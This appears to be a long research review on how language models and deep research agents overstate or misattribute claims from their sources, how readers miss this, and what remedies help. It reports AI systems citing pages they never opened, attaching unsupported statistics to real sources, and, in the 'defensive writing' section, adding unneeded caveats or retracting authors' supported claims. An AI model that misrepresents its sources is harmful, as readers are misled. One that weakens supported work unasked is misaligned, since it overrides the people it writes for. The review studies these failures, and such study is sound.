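A deep research agent may leave out a qualification because it never saw it. Singha Roy and colleagues examined the logs of two systems answering the 65 questions in ResearcherBench:

| | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents cited | 496 | 1,458 |
| Documents opened | 95 (19%) | 34 (2%) |
| Reports for which it opened no page | 45 of 65 | 44 of 65 |

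Luna worked almost entirely from the excerpts its search tool returned. Their median length was 585 characters, or roughly 90 words. An excerpt that short can easily include a paper's main result but leave out the paragraph about when the result fails. If the excerpt comes from the abstract, it may also state the result more confidently than any other part of the paper, judging by Thelwall's section-by-section ratings of papers.

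The two columns aren't quite comparable because the researchers identified opened pages differently in each system's logs. Sonnet 5 smoothed about twice as many of its conclusions as Luna, but the models differ in many other ways, so comparing only these two systems can't show that reading less causes more smoothing.

Singha Roy and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment. Giving the models the full documents reduced smoothing only modestly unless the researchers also told them to match their claims to the evidence. Not reading the full documents is thus a cause of smoothing, but apparently not the main one.

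Missing source text can't explain most of the failures in the other studies. The models in the clinical test had complete guideline sections, and those that summarized abstracts for Peters and Chin-Yee had the whole abstract. The models that reworded single sentences for Belem and colleagues were given only those sentences, and they still dropped hedges.

### Losses between agents

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents. One finds pages and summarizes them, another turns the summaries into notes, and an "orchestrator" writes the report from the notes. The agent that writes a conclusion may therefore never read the sentence in the source that limits it.

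Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. They compared each agent's sentences only with the material that this agent had received. An agent that faithfully repeats someone else's mistake is not at fault under this method. An LLM judge looked for four kinds of mistake:

- The agent's input doesn't fully support the sentence, which the researchers call a hallucination.
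- The sentence relies on input that had no citation.
- The input had a citation, but the agent dropped it.
- The agent kept some of the necessary citations but not all.

The researchers used 20 questions and sampled up to 10 sentences per agent for each. These are the shares of sentences with a mistake:

| Agent's task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize one page | no such step | 0.9% | 14.9% |
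| Summarize several search results | 62.0% | no such step | no such step |
| Write research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Draft the report | no such step | 61.6% | no such step |
| Assemble or edit the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents made few mistakes when they summarized a single page and many more when they combined material. Model quality explains some of the differences between systems, but probably not this increase. In MS-Agent, the system's weakest model, GPT-5 nano, wrote the page summaries. TrajectoryKit used the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, for every task, yet its error rate rose with each task, from 14.9% to 50.0% to 92.5%. The later tasks are also harder, so the number of handovers may not be the reason.

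Hirsch and colleagues then worked backward from faulty sentences in the final reports. They traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports to the orchestrator, 52.6% in MS-Agent's and 100% in TrajectoryKit's. This method probably exaggerates the orchestrator's share, because the search starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first agent that made a mistake. If the notes behind a sentence were also wrong, the error is still attributed only to the orchestrator.

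Most errors in AI-Q's reports were missing or incomplete citations, and about 31% were hallucinations. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95% of errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that doesn't contain it.

In one of the printed examples, an unsupported addition survived several handovers. AI-Q's search service summarized articles about a new US Space Force office for the region between the Earth and the Moon. It added that the office would put its tracking data into shared databases, but none of the retrieved pages supported this. The research agent repeated the claim in its notes with links to real articles. The orchestrator then wrote about "plans to integrate tracking data" into shared databases and kept the links. Both agents had represented their input correctly.

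The study is weaker evidence about lost hedges. For some of its decisions, the judge uses the same loose definition of full support as DeepRubric's reward, so a sentence that lost only the word "may" could still count as fully supported. The method matched the final human label for 76% of the 50 sentences checked.

Hirsch and colleagues also tried giving AI-Q's orchestrator word-for-word excerpts from the pages that the research agent's notes cited, instead of the notes themselves. On 50 questions, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information worked about equally well (69.6%). Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so these gains could be due to chance. The excerpts raised the share of relevant citations more, from 87.6% to 94.1%.

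This is also a partial test of writing from quotations, since the orchestrator had the sources' own words before it wrote anything. The small gain suggests that much of the problem remains even when a model has the quotations first.

### The habits of science writing

Models are trained on human writing, including press releases and news stories that exaggerate research, so they may have learned to make findings sound like discoveries. Belem and colleagues propose this as one reason models changed the certainty of findings more often when asked for a news story than when asked for a paraphrase.

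The models received the same sentences both times and only the request changed, so the comparison shows that asking for a particular genre changes how certain the output sounds. It doesn't show where this tendency came from. Finding that out would require training models on different texts.

Imitating journalists also can't be the whole explanation, because the models changed the certainty of claims more often than the journalists did, and they changed it even when they only paraphrased.

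Models drop some hedges when they shorten text, but they also replace cautious words with confident ones of similar length. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain than their originals. The effect of asking for news remained after they adjusted for length. Among rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models still made about 45–55% of their news rewrites more certain.

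Randomness in word choice can't explain the pattern either. Language models normally pick each word with some randomness, but when Belem and colleagues made the models always choose the most likely next word, distortion rose by 9–20%, mostly toward greater certainty. Confident wording therefore seems to be the models' default, and randomness sometimes leads them away from it.

Peters and Chin-Yee's results may have a related cause, since models seem to interpret generics more broadly than scientists do.

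### Rewards for sounding confident

After a language model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. If people prefer answers that sound sure, this process will teach the language model to sound sure.

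The main evidence is *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which compared models before and after training on human feedback. As Belem and colleagues summarize it, a preference for expressions of certainty appeared only after that training. The models that predicted human preferences also gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, as did the people whose judgments those models were trained on.

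This mechanism is plausible and there is evidence for each step, but the evidence comes from models answering questions. Belem and colleagues point out that nobody in that work asked models to reword a text without changing its meaning, so the work doesn't show what caused the distortion they measured. A direct test would be to have the same model rewrite the same findings before and after preference training.

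Further training doesn't always make models overstate claims. Two newer models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6-astra, often weakened claims instead. Their developers presumably used human preferences too, but perhaps gave different instructions to the people comparing the outputs.

Khan and Bhuyan tested whether a different reward, for correct final answers, affects citations. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it using this reward. The agents' citations moved to the altered passage about as often as the original model's did, and one agent did slightly worse. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so smaller effects remain possible. This reward doesn't seem to teach a model to cite the passage it used, but it doesn't seem to have caused the problem either.

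### Does the model strengthen what it believes?

A person who already thinks a treatment works may read "may help" as "helps". Models could similarly strengthen claims that match what they learned in training and weaken those that don't.

Belem and colleagues tested this on the scientific findings from SPICED. They asked each model whether it supported or opposed each claim and how certain it was, and combined the answers into one score. Then they compared the score with how much the model had raised or lowered the claim's certainty when rewriting it.

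There was no meaningful correlation between how strongly the model supported a finding and how much it strengthened that finding (Kendall rank correlation of about −0.1). Leaving ties aside, the finding the model supported more strongly was also the one it strengthened more in only about 45% of pairs. If belief were driving the changes, that figure should be well above 50%.

This is evidence against a strong version of the explanation, but the test was small, and Belem and colleagues describe it in a single paragraph on the limits of their study. They didn't try to change what a model believed, and a model's answer about its belief may not reflect what influences its writing. Many of the findings are also obscure. One suggests that farmland may help opossums spread, and a model is unlikely to have a firm belief about that. Belief could matter more for a famous claim that appears thousands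 of times in the model's training data.

A model can still add content from memory, even if its beliefs don't affect how certain its claims sound. In one of AI-Q's reports, the orchestrator described a Japanese study of what shoppers would pay for safer food and added two points that weren't in its notes. Some of what it added was in the cited study, and Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the model was already familiar with the subject.

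## Do readers notice the difference?

To notice an overstated claim, a reader has to read the quotation, compare it with the claim and see that the claim goes further. Researchers have tested parts of this process, but apparently not yet with accurate quotations beside overstated claims. Their experiments used broken links, wrong facts, one-sided highlights and differently worded findings, so conclusions about such quotations are partly inference.

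### Do readers look at the evidence?

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked on at least one source only 22–28% of the time. In their own experiment, they put the evidence on the same page as the AI system's answer. They gave 208 people eight claims each, with an AI verdict on every claim and two evidence documents one click away. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

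Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as their most useful source, whether or not the verdict was correct. They used the evidence less when the system also gave a written explanation, and those who trusted the system more tended to rely more on its explanations.

A quotation next to a claim therefore probably gets more attention than a link does. But these participants were crowdworkers asked to judge an AI system. Someone reading a long report for its conclusions may check much less.

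### Trust in answers with bad references

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested whether references make people trust an AI answer more. In March and April 2024, they showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable references, and another of 814 saw the same answers without them. Participants rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the average of these ratings was the trust score, from 1 to 7.

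References slightly raised trust (by 0.09 points) and willingness to share the answer (by 0.12). Bad references worked about as well as good ones. For seven of the questions, Li and Aral sometimes replaced one valid reference with a bad one. This lowered trust by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance.

That result is weaker evidence about quotations than it may seem. The bad reference was a broken link for five questions and a working link to an irrelevant page for the other two. Readers had to click to discover either problem, whereas an overstated claim and its quotation are both visible in the report. The estimate for irrelevant pages is also too imprecise to rule out that they cancel the whole benefit of having references.

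The two remaining questions are more relevant because Google's original answers to them misrepresented their sources. The answer about fighting inflation recommended remedies for deflation, raising government spending and cutting taxes, and cited an article about deflation. References still significantly raised trust in it. The answer about vaccines limited a booster to ages 19–26, although the cited article gave a much wider range. References made no significant difference to trust in that answer.

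Participants who were shown references spent about six seconds longer on each page and made 0.33 more clicks, counting clicks anywhere on the page, so they probably opened few of the links. Li and Aral also found no sign that people trusted the first answer less when it contained a bad reference, even though they looked most carefully at that answer.

People may also misjudge how much an AI text affects them. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) ranked AI summaries as less influential than user reviews, but the summaries were more influential about twice as often as participants reported. So readers who say they are skeptical of AI may still accept an overstated claim.

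### Catching wrong answers

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when people check AI answers. They had 162 people judge answers to questions about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, and the last saw a second AI's explanation of the answer.

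| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

The last row follows from the two above it. If $h$ is the share of correct answers that people accept and $d$ is the share of wrong answers they catch, then

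$$\text{correct judgments} = 0.7h + 0.3d, \qquad \text{accepted} = 0.7h + 0.3(1-d)$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves only $d$ to solve for.

The groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but they made very different errors. People given an AI explanation accepted almost every correct answer but missed well over half of the wrong ones. This is partly because the researchers had prompted the second AI to justify each answer, although it argued against some of the wrong ones instead. People given paragraphs caught the most wrong answers but also rejected about 16% of the correct ones, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't always contain the information they needed. A quotation that is too short could likewise make readers reject a claim that the source supports.

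Like the paragraphs, a quotation is in the source's words. However, a search program chose the paragraphs by matching words, while a model chooses a quotation to support its own claim. Quotations might therefore be more persuasive than the paragraphs were, and less useful for catching errors.

The errors in this experiment were also cruder than most overstatements. One wrong answer placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada, which is much easier to spot than a missing "may". Participants did worse on answers that were lists or summaries, and on those they were significantly more accurate with the full article than with the AI explanation.

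Other experiments also found that well-placed evidence helps readers judge AI answers. *PageGuide* (2026) tested a browser extension that shows the evidence for an AI answer on the web page itself. Across 92 users, the share of correct answers that people judged accurately rose from 71% to 86%, and the share of wrong answers rose from 60% to 70%. The time needed to check a correct answer fell from 82 seconds to 71, but the time for a wrong one barely changed.

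The order of the evidence also matters. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people who received evidence sentences one at a time in ranked order verified claims successfully 94% of the time, compared with 74% for those who received a selected set. The ranked-order group also read fewer sentences, 2.5 on average versus 3.9.

*HoT* (2025) found that highlighting the key facts in a question and its answer cut checking time by nearly 25%, but it also cites earlier work in which poor highlights made people less accurate.

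### Accurate highlights that leave something out

*eTracer* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to the problem of overstated claims attached to accurate quotations. The researchers gave 30 people AI answers beside the full source documents and asked whether to include each sentence as it stood. Of the 35 sentences, 15 had only supporting evidence in the documents, and 20 also had evidence against them. People had chosen the highlights in advance, so they were as accurate as a genuine quotation.

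| What participants saw | Contradicted sentences they declined to include |
|---|---|
| Documents without highlights | 27.9% |
| Supporting sentences in green | 23.4% |
| Supporting sentences in green, contradicting ones in red | 51.9% |

Green highlights alone did not help people find the conflicts. Chu and colleagues suspect a "false-completeness bias", in which readers see highlighted support and assume that nothing else matters. The result fits this explanation, but the difference between 27.9% and 23.4% could be chance (p = 0.135), and 30 people are too few to detect a small effect. The evidence that red highlights help is much stronger. Even so, participants included almost half of the contradicted sentences, and some may have thought this reasonable because those sentences did have support.

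This experiment is most relevant to quotations taken out of context and conclusions that ignore contrary sources. Participants could see the contradicting text and usually didn't act on it, so a reader who has only the supporting quotation would presumably do no better. The experiment is weaker evidence about dropped hedges, where the quotation itself contains the words that limit the claim.

### Modest to the writer, sweeping to the reader

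A reader can compare a claim and its quotation carefully and still see no difference if both sound equally broad. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters and colleagues tested how broadly laypeople and experts interpret the same finding. Their sample included 192 laypeople, defined as having at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 experts with higher degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. They also ran ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 50 times each.

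Each participant read 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine. Across participants, every conclusion appeared in three versions, one as a generic, one in the past tense and one with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests that"). Participants rated from 1 to 5 how broadly each conclusion applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it.

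Overall, people and models rated the past-tense versions 0.36 points narrower than the generics and the hedged versions 0.30 points narrower. They rated the past-tense versions slightly more credible than the generics (by 0.05) and the hedged versions less credible (by 0.14). So writers don't seem to lose credibility by replacing a generic with the past tense.

The groups differed as follows, in points above or below the laypeople's ratings:

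| Group | How broadly it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

The 39 experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople. This suggests, though the sample is small, that knowledge of the field matters more than education in general.

Peters and colleagues present these figures as differences on generics alone. However, the figures are almost identical to the paper's estimates for all three wordings together, which shouldn't happen if the gap between groups depends on the wording, as the paper also reports. They are probably averages across the three wordings. If so, the reported interactions imply that psychologists rated generics only about 0.1 points narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers about 0.4 points narrower.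 For past-tense claims, the gap would be about 0.6 points for both groups of researchers.

On either reading, laypeople and these experts disagreed most about the past tense. Suppose a report claims that a drug "is effective" and quotes a trial in which it "was superior to placebo". A specialist may see that the quotation describes one group of patients, while a layperson may read it as a statement about patients in general, so that the claim seems to match. Nobody in the experiment saw two wordings side by side, though, and seeing them together might make the difference easier to notice.

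One of the test sentences was "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." A cardiologist who writes this knows which patients took part in the trials, at what doses and for how long, and may assume that readers will take those limits into account. A reader without that knowledge can take the sentence as a much broader claim than the cardiologist intended.

Psychologists and biomedical researchers distinguished the past tense from generics more sharply than laypeople did. If they simply treated generics as shorthand for qualified claims, they should have rated the two about equally. Peters and colleagues conclude that these experts recognize generics as broad and are wary of them. The experts may still write generics for brevity, or because they misjudge how others will read them. The experiment tested experts only as readers, so this explanation of why they write generics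 is conjecture.

When people were asked how to report a significant result of medium size, 64% of those who chose a wording preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified version 52% of the time, partly on the grounds that it was easier for non-experts to use. DeepSeek's choices were closer to people's.

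Participants saw each sentence without context, and a high rating may mean only that the sentence sounds broad, not that the reader believes the finding applies to everyone.

### What readers remember

A misleading summary can also change what people remember. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed people a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later gave them an accurate or misleading summary. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), the 331 participants read the summary 24 to 48 hours after the video. Those given an accurate summary recalled a key detail correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those given a misleading one. Telling participants that an AI had written the summary didn't protect them.

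This experiment used a video and a wrong detail, not an overstated claim paired with an accurate quotation. The participants had also seen the event themselves, whereas most people who read about a clinical trial know only what is in the report. These readers might remember the claim and forget the "may" in the quotation beside it, but the experiment didn't test that.

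## What makes overstated claims rarer?

Readers often miss a gap between a claim and its evidence, so it is better to prevent or repair overstated claims before anyone reads them. The largest reduction so far came in a test by Singha Roy and colleagues, who more than halved the share of smoothed conclusions by both giving research agents the full text of their sources and telling them how to match their conclusions to the evidence. Short instructions in a prompt have had smaller effects, and one backfired.

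### Asking for accuracy

An obvious first step is to tell the model to be accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee tried this with a prompt that told models not to introduce any inaccuracies. It increased the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Here is how many of each model's summaries of 100 medical abstracts were generalized, compared with 20 of the abstracts themselves:

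| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Across these six models, the average rate of generalized conclusions rose from 52.5% with the simple prompt to 64.3% with the accuracy prompt. That makes them about 1.2 times as frequent, although the paper describes them as about twice as likely. DeepSeek accounts for more than half of the increase. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with the accuracy prompt. The step-by-step prompt had no significant effect overall, but it helped LLaMA 3.3 and made DeepSeek considerably worse.

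Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but haven't tested, that the warning may work like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant. The prompt also doesn't define an inaccuracy. Most readers wouldn't call it inaccurate to change "was associated" to "is associated", so the warning gives a model little reason to keep the past tense. That could explain why the prompt didn't help, but not why it did harm.

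They also propose that developers add a hidden instruction to every request, telling models to summarize results in the past tense. This would almost certainly lower their count of overgeneralizations, which depends heavily on tense. It might help readers less, because a past-tense sentence such as "Enoxaparin was more effective than aspirin" still leaves out the patients' osteoarthritis and the 90-day limit.

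### Asking for the original certainty

Instructions that name a specific error have worked somewhat better. Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one after another, to their prompts for rewriting scientific findings: to keep the meaning intact, not to add unsupported content, and not to change how certain the text sounded.

With all three in place, including an explicit instruction about certainty, the share of paraphrases that made a finding sound more certain or less certain than the original fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. For news rewrites, it fell from 64.3% to 41.9%.

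The third instruction mainly reduced overstatement. The share of paraphrases that sounded more certain than the original fell from 26.7% to 25.8% with the first instruction, 24.6% with the second and 19.4% with the third. The share that sounded less certain fell less overall, from 23.9% to 20.7%. With the third instruction, models that had tended to overstate findings overstated and understated them about equally often.

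This is an improvement for a cited report, since an understated claim is usually less harmful than an overstated one, but it doesn't make any particular sentence reliable. The researchers always added the instructions in the same order, so the results don't show how well the instruction about certainty would work alone.

The second instruction resembles the accuracy prompt that backfired for Peters and Chin-Yee, but it did no harm here. The models here were mostly newer and the measure was different, so the results don't contradict each other. They suggest that a prompt's effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another.

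### Asking for complete quotations

In the clinical test, Zhang and colleagues got better results when they stopped asking for "SHORT" quotations and asked for passages that support every point of a claim. These are the percentages of all claims with full support from a genuine quotation:

| Model | Original prompt, average of three runs | New prompt, one run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 79.9 | 88.6 | +8.7 |
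| gpt-5.4 | 78.4 | 88.2 | +9.8 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 70.7 | 82.7 | +12.0 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 65.3 | 78.6 | +13.3 |
| gemini-3.6-flash | 65.0 | 67.9 | +2.9 |
| claude-opus-5 | 41.2 | 54.0 | +12.8 |
| kimi-k3 | 36.7 | 45.8 | +9.1 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 13.0 | 8.3 | −4.7 |

Thirteen of the fourteen models improved with the new prompt. The paper compares the new prompt with the first run of the old one, which gives an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Several models did unusually badly in that run, so the average of all three runs is a fairer baseline, and it gives an average gain of 7.4 points.

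The exception, gpt-4.1-mini, gave citations for fewer of its claims under the new prompt and copied quotations less accurately. The share of its claims with a genuine quotation fell from 36.3% to 21.1%. Asking for fuller quotations can evidently worsen the results of a model that already has trouble quoting.

This is a good improvement for one changed instruction, but much of the problem remains. For claude-opus-5, the change closed only about a third of the gap between the original score and 85.1%, the share of claims that the supplied guideline text could support.

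The search for missing evidence behind that 85.1% could probably also be used to repair answers. After a model writes its answer, a second model could look for passages that cover the missing points, and a program could confirm that the passages are genuine before adding them. Zhang and colleagues used the search only to measure how much evidence was available, so nobody knows how well readers would cope with the extra quotations. This repair would also do little to reduce overstatements, because a second quotation rarely justifies dropping the "may" in the first.

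### Does a lower temperature help?

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At 0, it nearly always picks the most likely next word. Two studies tested this setting and got what look like opposite results:

| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Temperatures compared | 0 and 0.7 | 0 and 1 |
| Task | Summarize a text | Reword one sentence |
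| What counts as an error | A generic, the present tense or a recommendation that the original lacks | Any change in how certain the text sounds |
| Result at temperature 0 | Odds of a generalized conclusion 76% lower | Certainty distortion 9–20% higher, mostly toward greater certainty |

The 76% is again a change in odds. If half of a model's summaries were generalized at a temperature of 0.7, the result would imply about 19% at a temperature of 0. That is still a large drop. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of 0 for important work.

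Both results could be correct because the two studies measure different changes. The first study counts a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as an error, although that change hardly affects certainty. Only the second study counts a change from "the results suggest" to "the results show". A temperature of 0 might make a model more likely both to copy an abstract's past tense and to replace a cautious verb with a common, confident one.

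The models may also matter. Peters and Chin-Yee collected only 400 of their 4,300 abstract summaries at a temperature of 0, and their regression had to separate the effect of temperature from the effects of the model and the prompt. Belem and colleagues tested mostly newer models, but their largest increase was for Llama 3.3 70B, which Peters and Chin-Yee also tested. The clearest test would be to run the same models on the same texts at both temperatures and score the results with both methods.

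Until someone does that, a low temperature isn't a dependable remedy. Many chatbot websites don't let users change it anyway.

### Full documents and calibration instructions

Research agents often cite pages they have never opened. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore tested whether GPT Luna 5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 would smooth fewer conclusions if they had the complete documents. For 61 questions from ResearcherBench, they gave each agent the documents it had cited in its original report, turned off web search and had it write the report again.

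They also tested a set of calibration instructions, with and without the documents. The instructions told the agent to:

- give the setting in which a result holds and not generalize beyond it
- report disagreements between sources instead of silently choosing a side
- avoid combining separate findings into a stronger conclusion than the sources establish
- avoid conclusive language unless the sources clearly warrant it
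- say so if the sources don't support a conclusion

These are the percentages of main conclusions that were materially smoothed:

| Condition | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29.4 | 60.9 |
| Web search and instructions | 25.7 | 44.2 |
| Full documents | 23.4 | 50.7 |
| Full documents and instructions | 12.1 | 25.1 |

For both agents, the combination reduced smoothing by more than the two separate reductions added together. This makes sense, because an agent can't report a condition it hasn't seen, and one that has seen the condition may still leave it out unless the prompt asks for it. Hirsch and colleagues made similar changes to AI-Q and found that each had only a small effect separately, but they didn't report a test of both together.

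The improved conclusions often kept their main point. In its original report on combining federated learning with distillation in healthcare, Luna called a layered set of safeguards the most credible approach. That conclusion scored 3 on the five-point smoothing scale. When given the documents and instructions, Luna still recommended the layered approach but added that the documents don't support claiming that it eliminates the technical or legal barriers, and the new conclusion scored 1.

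Not every conclusion improved in this way. When asked to compare two papers on training models to reason, Luna first wrote that one of them, LIMO, appeared stronger across benchmarks (scored 4). With the documents alone, it wrote that LIMO reported higher scores but that differences in evaluation prevented a controlled comparison (scored 1). With the instructions as well, the closest matching conclusion was that LIMO is the "more explanatory and curation-focused paper" (scored 3).

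The experiment has a practical limitation, because each agent needed a first report to find the documents. A normal system would have to search, download the full pages and then write, which would take considerable computation. The documents cited in one report came to about 117,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for Luna and 324,000 for Sonnet 5.

The instructions also describe almost exactly the errors that SmoothScore penalizes. The improvement still counts, because readers would want an agent to avoid those errors. But SmoothScore penalizes only conclusions that go too far, so a vague or overly cautious one can get a perfect score. The reports didn't obviously lose substance, though. They were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the originals and contained only about 10% fewer main conclusions.

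### Revising with the evidence already gathered

Another option is to revise a finished report. Singha Roy and colleagues gave each agent its original report along with the supporting and contrary evidence that SmoothScore had collected for its conclusions. They then graded the revised reports with ResearcherBench's expert-written rubrics:

| Material for the revision | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
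|---|---|---|
| None | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| All cited documents | +4.1 | +9.7 |
| Evidence collected by SmoothScore | +4.4 | +12.0 |

The original reports scored 68.3 and 64.4. The collected evidence worked at least as well as the full documents, although it was about a tenth as long for Luna and a fifth as long for Sonnet 5. Revision without new material barely helped, even though it made the reports about one and a half times as long, so length alone doesn't explain the gains.

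The rubrics measure the overall quality of a report, including whether it covers the important points. A revision can therefore raise the score by adding a missing topic, even if it leaves an overstated conclusion unchanged. The result shows that the collected evidence helps a writer, but it doesn't show how much overstatement the revision removed.

### Checks before publication

A publisher can also block a report until every claim passes a check. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a "citation ledger" that the researchers used on their own draft. Every quantitative claim in their grading criteria needed a word-for-word quotation and its location in a fixed copy of the source. The check ran automatically, and any failure blocked publication.

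Five of the first 15 claims failed. One contradicted its source, and four were broader than the evidence. In one case, two versions of the criteria attributed the same headline figure to different groups in an experiment, and the discrepancy was discovered only when a program compared both with the source. Of the 26 claims in the final ledger, 25 passed and one is labeled as the researchers' own arithmetic.

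Fifteen claims from one draft are too few to estimate a general error rate. But the writer had read the papers and had no deadline, so the example shows that careful writers need this check too. A ledger check has to compare meanings, because searching the source for the quoted words would not have caught the four broad claims.

Numerical claims are easier to check than other claims. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes an AI system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. The system records every value from the experiments in a list that the writing agent can read but not change. After the agent writes a draft, a program extracts each numerical claim and looks for a matching value from the same experimental condition. If a number in the abstract or results has no match, the system rejects the whole document. In other sections, it replaces the number with a visible placeholder.

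A report writer could apply the same idea to quotations by flagging any number in a claim that doesn't appear in the quotation beside it. This check would have caught the unsupported starting time in the aspirin example, but it would miss a dropped "may", a group broader than the one in the quotation, or an added word such as "safe".

For errors like these, Belem and colleagues suggest having a model write several versions and using a second model to reject any that change the source's certainty. *RIGOURATE* could provide part of such a check, since it gives each claim an exaggeration score and a brief justification. Belem and colleagues also suggest training models on rewrites that preserve certainty, or penalizing changes of certainty during reinforcement learning. They didn't test any of these methods. A penalty would have to apply to both increases and decreases in certainty, or the model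 could avoid it by hedging everything.

### The cost of too much caution

Liao and colleagues show that attempts to reduce overstatement can lead to "defensive writing", their term for changes that narrow or question a claim without support in the material the model was given.

The wording of the request affected how often models softened claims and how many qualifications they added. When the prompt asked for polishing, models softened 3–11% of the authors' claims. Most prompts that mentioned peer review raised this to 14–33%. Models softened claims most often when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. GPT-6-astra added fewer unsupported qualifications when asked to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants than when asked for scientific accuracy, but still far more than when asked to polish.

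Having a model criticize its own work was riskier. In another experiment, each model reviewed a paragraph and then revised it to address the review. After one round, GPT-5.5 had retracted 10.8% of the authors' claims, GPT-5.6-sol 18.3% and GPT-6-astra 25.3%, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one paragraph, the authors had claimed that a network "has better stability properties", but the revised version explicitly stated that they did not claim this. After three rounds, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length.

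GPT-6-astra was right to weaken some of the claims in the single rewrites. The two PhD students who checked the changed claims against the full papers agreed that 20 had been overstated or contradicted by the paper's results, and they considered all 20 changes warranted. They also agreed that four had been fully supported, and they considered those changes unnecessary. It is hard to get a model to weaken only the claims that need it, especially when it is given just one paragraph of a paper.

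AI reviewers may add to the problem of unnecessary caveats. Two models scored paragraphs revised to anticipate a reviewer's concerns higher than paragraphs that were only polished. When the researchers removed only the unsupported qualifications from the revised paragraphs, overall scores fell by 0.82 points out of 10. Part of that drop may reflect lost content, since the removal also shortened the text. Even so, developers who train a writing model on an AI reviewer's scores could unintentionally reward caveats that readers don't need.

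Four human readers had the opposite reaction to GPT-6-astra's rewrites, rating the more defensive versions harder to read (5.05 versus 5.75 out of 7) and the authors less certain (3.38 versus 4.35 out of 5). They answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions. Four people can't represent readers in general, but the drop in apparent certainty is unsurprising given so many added qualifications.

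Most measures of support can't detect claims that are weaker than their evidence, because a weaker claim is easier to support. The certainty measure by Belem and colleagues is an exception, since it counts both increases and decreases in certainty. Anyone who tests a remedy for overstatement should also count the claims that became too weak.

### Checking one claim by hand

A writer can check a claim against its quotation in five steps:

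1. List the claim's points, including any numbers, groups, comparisons and reasons.
2. Mark the words in the quotation that cover each point.
3. Read the text around the quotation, looking for the missing points and for limits that the quotation leaves out.
4. Compare the scope and certainty of the claim with those of the source.
5. Narrow the claim, extend the quotation or split the sentence.

The claim about two statins that glm-5.2 made in the clinical test is a good example. It concerns patients at high risk of ASCVD (atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, in which fatty deposits narrow the arteries). The first two steps give this table, where LDL-C is LDL cholesterol:

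| Point in the claim | Words in the quotation | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| The drugs are atorvastatin and rosuvastatin | "Atorvastatin and rosuvastatin" | Yes |
| The doses are 40–80 mg and 20–40 mg | none | No |
| The drugs are preferred at high ASCVD risk | "preferred for patients at high/very high ASCVD risk" | Yes |
| They can lower LDL-C by at least 50% | "can achieve high-intensity LDL-C reductions" | The reduction, but not the figure |
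| They are preferred because of this reduction | "and" | No |

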